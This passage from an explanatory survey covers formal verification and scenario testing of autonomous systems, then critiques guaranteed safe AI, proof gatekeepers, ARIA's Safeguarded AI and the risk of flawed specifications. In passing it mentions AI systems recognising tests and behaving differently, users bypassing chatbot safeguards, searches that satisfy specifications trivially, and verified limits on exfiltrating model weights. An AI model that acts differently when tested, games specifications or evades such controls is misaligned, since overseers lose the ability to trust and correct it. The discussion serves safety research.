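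Most of the improvement came from the second row, where the new pictures covered the same range of conditions as the test. Concentrating on known failures added a few points at most. In a further experiment, the researchers enlarged the second-row network's training set by 20%. With more pictures of the general kind, the network met the requirement in 85% of runs. With pictures from the failure distribution that the cross-entropy sampler had learned, it stayed at 82%, and with pictures of the crossing it fell to 73%. Adding counterexamples to a training set can therefore make a system worse, because training on one kind of scene can reduce performance on others.

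Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

### From the simulator to a test track

Both of these studies depend on simulated pictures. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined how far simulated failures carry over to a real vehicle. The researchers built a detailed copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They then took a self-driving Lincoln to the real site. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system.

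They chose a single scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road, and walks on. The Scenic program sampled three numbers: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The specification was G (dist > 2.5), measured in metres from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre of the car, so the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead must stay more than 0.4 metres from the bumper.

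VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2% violated the specification. The researchers selected seven test cases from these simulations and ran them 23 times on a track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Some of these cases were marginal, meaning that they had been safe in simulation but were close to failures.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
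|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Track tests confirmed 62.5% of the unsafe outcomes and 93.3% of the safe ones. One of the five confirmed failures was a collision with the dummy. This is a good result for the search, because only one in fifty of the simulated runs was unsafe and track tests are slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to do around 25 runs.

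With so few runs, the percentages are rough. Even if all the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% for the unsafe outcomes and 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. Individual runs also differed greatly from the simulation. In one marginal case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but on the track it once came within 1.94 metres. In another, five runs of the same test gave minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres.

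The researchers also compared whole trajectories by measuring the worst deviation between two paths in space and time. If that deviation were small enough, a guarantee proved in the simulator would carry over to the track. The deviation was between 5 and 11 (in metres or seconds) for the four runs with accurate position data, and the researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support such guarantees. Some of the mismatch arose because the equipment required a person to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

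Replaying the recordings suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which the car alternated between giving way and going first. Testing the detector alone would have missed five of the six. The researchers report no changes to the car, so the study doesn't show whether fixing these faults would have made it safer on the track.

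### Why a clean search isn't a proof

These studies are evidence that a formal specification and an explicit environment model help engineers find and explain failures. They aren't examples of correct-by-construction design. Dreossi and colleagues describe their 2018 loop as an instance of CEGIS, but its oracle is a falsifier, and the loop ends when the search stops without finding a counterexample or the accuracy is good enough. No verifier accepted the detector or TaxiNet. All three studies come from the group that built the tools, although Boeing took part in one, and LG and the American Automobile Association in another.

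Even if 4,000 random taxiing simulations produced no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.07%, and that figure would apply only to X-Plane, with the weather and starting positions in the Scenic program. An active sampler would not give such a figure, because it is designed to pick unusual scenes, and the share that fails doesn't measure how often the system fails in normal use.

### Estimating probabilities since 2025

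Newer work with these tools tries to supply the missing probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulation with formal proof for a simplified version of the braking car. The car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance readings. The paper assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median lies between two accurate readings or equals one of them, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved this in Lean.

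The proof covered 35% of the scenes, so the researchers could use all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had shown with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of encounters. Testing the whole system without the proof gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower bounds were 99.81% with the proof and 99.61% without it, at 99.9% confidence.

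The method makes good use of what engineers already know, but the bounds depend on guarantees that the researchers assumed for the example. A formula that adds a little random noise to the true distance also stands in for the camera and its network, so the example leaves out the hard part of the braking problem. Even then, 94.59% would still allow a violation in one encounter out of 19. The researchers spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the braking car by hand. For the drone, the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, which is safe because Lean checks every proof.

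Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, reduce the number of simulations in another way. They simulate a neural driving controller separately on a straight road, a bend, a junction and a roundabout, then combine the results to estimate how it would perform on routes made of these pieces. A car may enter a junction faster after a straight road than when the simulation starts there, so they give each junction run a weight that depends on how likely its starting state is after the previous piece.

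They compared these estimates with direct simulation for 28 combinations of route and specification. Most agreed to within a few percentage points, and the largest difference was 11.6 points. The specifications concern driving style, such as not stopping twice, rather than collisions. For the two safety specifications on fixed routes, the combined estimate was higher than the direct one in nine cases out of ten, by up to 7.8 points. Overestimates make a system look safer than it is. With equal computing time on a single route, the two methods were equally accurate, so the benefit comes from reusing simulations for many routes.

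Other researchers are trying to prove that the system meets the taxiing requirement instead of testing it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with an image generator trained on X-Plane pictures, simplified the generator so that a verifier could handle it, and divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells. The 2026 paper tests learned world models on taxiing and emergency braking, and describes braking as the benchmark still open.

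Writing scenarios is also becoming easier, although this does not change what a successful test can prove. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes at writing automotive scenarios in Scenic, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents a comparable tool for OpenSCENARIO DSL, another scenario language.

### What certifying bodies accept

A manufacturer seeking approval for a product usually submits an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Vin and colleagues point out that these arguments routinely include evidence weaker than proof, such as tests and manufacturers' specifications. ScenicProver generates an assurance case automatically and records which claims depend on proofs, which on simulations and which on assumptions.

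Civil aviation has accepted formal proofs for conventional software since 2011, when a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, called DO-333, allowed them to replace some tests. The position for learned components was much less settled at the start of 2025:

| Document | Status at the start of 2025 | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Second issue, March 2024; guidance, not binding rules | One possible way to support claims about a trained model, such as its robustness |
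| ARP6983/ED-324, from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE | Joint draft for aviation, unpublished | Optional; the draft concerns the development process |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard | Optional evidence within a wider safety argument |

EASA had gone furthest in examining formal methods. In 2023, it and the aerospace company Collins published a study on how these methods could support the approval of learned components. None of the three documents made a formal proof compulsory, and a proof of robustness alone would not be enough under any of them. Developers would also need evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the component will operate, and the safety of the system around it.

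## Does the approach extend to general-purpose AI?

Each system described so far has one job, and engineers can state its main requirement in a sentence, such as "the car stops before the obstacle" or "the aeroplane stays near the line". Nobody can do this for a general-purpose system, like a language model that answers medical questions, writes software and operates other programs. Its environment includes everyone who uses it and whatever they do with its answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes a version of the approach, called guaranteed safe AI, that is meant to cover such systems. Seshia and Wing are among the paper's 17 co-authors.

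### World model, safety specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts, which correspond closely to the verification problem S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. A world model takes the place of E and predicts what would happen after a given AI output. A safety specification takes the place of Φ and defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation continues.

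Dalrymple and colleagues take many other ideas from verified AI, including specifications for the whole system, contracts between components, simplified models of neural networks, and runtime monitors with a fallback. Their self-driving example is similar to the braking car. The world model is a set of traffic scenarios, which they suggest writing in a language such as Scenic. The specification is a ranked set of rules, and a backup system has to meet a smaller set of rules when the car leaves those scenarios.

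The specification should also state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, for instance as a yearly limit on accidents of a given size. The world model has to allow for "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability, which matters most when modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and having the verifier check every one. This avoids the need for an accurate model of the human mind, but no design passes if the set includes drivers who swerve into the car, and leaving them out means the proof doesn't cover them.

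The larger departure is that guaranteed safe AI needs a safe system around the network but doesn't require the network itself to be built from the specification. The network can remain a black box if the verifier can show that its outputs are acceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users bypassed its precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case more testing of the same kind would not help.

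### Levels of guarantee

The paper grades each part on a scale of how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have audited in full | 4: models proven to follow from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
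| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

On these scales, the braking car's G (d > 5) is a Level 3 specification. VerifAI's search for failing scenes is roughly a Level 4 verifier, and a sound network verifier reaches Level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues require at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. At Level 8, the tool can output after a finite time how much of the input space it has left uncovered.

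The world-model scale is harder to apply. The paper puts hand-built models of the kind used for aircraft and self-driving cars at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physics, and nobody has such a proof for a Scenic program. A high grade on one of the three scales also doesn't make up for a low grade on another, so a Level 9 proof about a Level 1 simulator shows only how the system behaves in that simulator.

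### AI help with models and proofs

Writing all this by hand would take far too long, so Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to do most of it. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which experts can read and correct. They could also propose specifications, criticise them, and look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

Proofs are the most promising part, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them, so nobody has to trust the prover. The paper sketches a training loop for a prover. A translation model turns statements from the mathematical literature into formal ones, and the prover tries to prove them. If it succeeds and the formal statement is useful in the same way as the informal original, the pair becomes training data for the translator. The prover would interact only with a theorem prover and learn nothing beyond mathematics and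 computer science, which is supposed to limit the harm it could do.

The translation step has no checker of that kind. A mistranslated theorem may be easier to prove than the right one, and the usefulness test is only a heuristic.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call provable safety the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson criticizes both their paper and the one by Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that bugs wouldn't make the program fail, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars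 missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

Safety proofs would be even harder to produce in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to come with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point, which nobody has.

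Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. If the verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The braking car makes 72,000 decisions an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 93% for an hour's drive and practically zero for a thousand hours. A 99% guarantee for a thousand hours would need an ε of about 1.4 in ten billion. To establish that by driving, testers would have to observe about 300,000 hours without a single modelling error. The formula is pessimistic, since most modelling errors don't cause accidents, but it shows how quickly the guarantee can shrink once uncertainty is included.

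They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, someone must be able to model the world it operates in accurately. This doesn't follow, because a plan needs a model that is right about one course of events, while a safety proof needs one that covers every harmful course. The AI's model may also exist only in its parameters, in a form no verifier can use. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. That is true, and it is a good reason to write one, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them more accurate.

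A better answer is to prove something narrower. Omohundro explains that under the DNA proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes only those. No program would have to work out which sequences are safe, so there would be no need to simulate bodies. Someone would still have to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes, which is another of Dickson's objections. Tamper-resistant hardware could help with that.

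Dickson's objection therefore survives against guarantees about open-ended physical outcomes, and fails against guarantees about what a particular machine will accept, produce or transmit.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful replaces this difficulty with another, because nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise all these problems themselves.

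They reply that engineers can specify the whole system instead of its parts, choose conditions stricter than necessary, or learn a specification from human judgements. They add that nearly every approach to AI safety has to formalise what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. But a developer who trains a chatbot on human ratings doesn't claim to have proved anything. That developer can use a rough measure of harm to improve the chatbot, whereas a proof based on the same measure would include all its errors.

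The paper's own examples show the limits of the approach. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that both versions behave the same and the new one lacks certain security holes. Engineers can formalise much of that. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and for a medical system it is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. These specifications describe what we want without indicating how to turn it into formulas, which remains a valid objection to using the approach for general assistants.

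### Are the provable properties the ones that matter?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that people overstate what it can do. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than any verifier can usefully handle. Proofs that treat the model's rounded arithmetic as exact also don't apply to the model that runs. It is possible to prove properties that nobody was worried about, such as that the model's output probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

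He thinks a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

Omohundro accepts the point about large networks and proposes a gatekeeper in response, a program between the AI and the world that lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The AI can have any number of parameters, because the gatekeeper checks the proof and never analyses the network. The shield and the Simplex switch also treat the learned component as untrusted, but the gatekeeper is stricter.

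The objection rules out proofs about the weights of a large model, but not the use of the gatekeeper for outputs with a formal meaning, such as a drone's flight plan or a piece of code, which can come with a proof. A paragraph of medical advice can come with one only if someone has first defined harm.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to replacing general AI with verified tools because conventional software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. That claim seems too strong, since much of what people ask of a language model, from comforting a friend to editing a letter, has no formal statement. In this reply, Omohundro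 also doesn't explain how to stop someone else from running the model without a gatekeeper.

### What if no short proof exists?

A gatekeeper needs a proof for every output, but a hard task may have good answers without short proofs. A chess program can choose a winning move that nobody can prove to be winning. If the opponent has about 30 possible replies each turn, a proof that covers every reply for ten turns has 30¹⁰ branches, or almost 600 trillion.

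In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but an engineer can limit a program to a million steps, which makes it trivial to prove that it stops. The drawback is that the program may stop just before it finds the answer.

The approach works when safety is easier to prove than success at the task. A robot that plays chess doesn't need a proof that its move wins, only that the move is legal and its arm won't hit the other player. For a new drug, safety is itself the hard question, and limiting the search doesn't answer it. A gatekeeper that requires a proof would reject good drugs along with bad ones. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed safe systems to remain competitive, but it is unknown how much requiring proofs would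 reduce their usefulness.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The goal in its first thesis, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

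On 20 May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, with two main changes. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to building tools. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

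The tools are for "fleets" of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. One plan is a database that accepts a new statement only with a proof, so everything in it is true as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verified components such as the seL4 kernel have already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

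Ammann accepts that a direct proof may be intractable for some systems, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. The thesis proposes neural certificates for these systems, on the grounds that checking a certificate takes far less work than finding it. For neural controllers, however, checking has often been the bottleneck. ARIA is betting that better methods and much more automated search will change this.

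### Proving what the model produces

The new thesis reflects a wider shift in what researchers try to prove. They use a model to write a program, chip design or controller, then prove that the output meets its specification, rather than proving that the model itself is safe. An AI could write the braking car's controller together with a proof that it keeps d above v²/16. If a sound checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the AI was careless or malicious, as long as the theorem captures the intended requirement. The proof still does not cover the car's detector or anything else the AI might do.

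Verified software can also restrict an AI from outside. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests network equipment that provably limits how much data an AI agent can upload, verified boundaries between agents that share a computer, and audit logs that are provably complete. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte of model parameters through that equipment would take almost three years. Engineers can specify such a limit in bytes without having to define harm, but it applies only to data that passes through the verified equipment.

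Until recently, formally verified software was rare because it took so much labour to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that researchers had verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, but that industrial engineers seldom used formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft. He expects AI to make these methods mainstream. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At that ratio of proof to code, verifying the toolkit would take 48,000 to 160,000 lines of proof.

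AI systems can now write formal text on that scale. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists a verified library of 91,000 lines on the gaps between prime numbers and a collection of 986,000 lines on economics written by language models. These counts measure the volume of the text, not its difficulty or value. The paper is about one formal-methods specialist who worked with a fleet of AI agents. Its main claim is the economic one that, at the speed of AI, verification stops being an overhead and becomes what makes the output usable. The case is self-reported, and the paper doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

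Benchmarks with a fixed set of problems are better evidence. In the Natural Synthesis study, GPT-5.5 outperformed the dedicated tools at writing verified circuits, but the circuits were small and people had already written their specifications. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) is closer to practical use. It tests whether AI agents can prove that designs for real systems, written in the specification language TLA+, are correct.

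### Why cheap proofs make specifications the weak point

If a specification is subtly wrong, proving that the system meets it will not reveal the error. Suppose a language model writes the specification for the braking car's controller and uses "estimated distance" instead of "true distance". The controller may provably keep the estimated distance above 5 metres, but the car could still hit a pedestrian if the detector placed them 20 metres too far away.

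This risk isn't new, but automatic search makes it more serious. When people wrote the programs, a programmer who knew the purpose would usually do something sensible in cases the specification didn't cover. An automatic search keeps any program that the checker accepts. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a search may well find that program first because it is the simplest.

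Faster proving also increases the number of specifications that people must review, without making the review itself faster. If a system has 20 verified components and each specification independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%, even if every proof is valid.

The Natural Synthesis study gives some evidence of how often AI gets specifications wrong. Gemini translated short descriptions of circuits into formulas, and about a quarter of the circuits that met its formulas were not proved to meet the human-written ones. Most software has no reference formula to compare with. Researchers have begun to evaluate specification writing separately, with environments such as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026).

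Ammann likewise argues that people are still needed to audit the specifications and the assumptions around them, because trust comes to depend on these as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is funding tools that would show the auditor edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Constructing a proof may also expose a weakness in the stated property, as *TLAPS-Bench* notes. Ammann leaves open how much all this depends on the AI being reliable, which matters most if the same system writes the specification and helps to audit it.

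Dalrymple and colleagues suggest looking for cases where two specifications differ. This seems especially practical because an engineer can judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. For the braking car, a tool could compare "always stay more than 5 metres away" with a version that makes an exception when someone pulls out too close in front of the car. The engineer would be shown a driver pulling out at 4 metres and would decide whether the car is at fault. But the tool can only find cases on which the two versions disagree, so if neither requires the car to make progress, it will not reveal that a car that never leaves the garage satisfies both.
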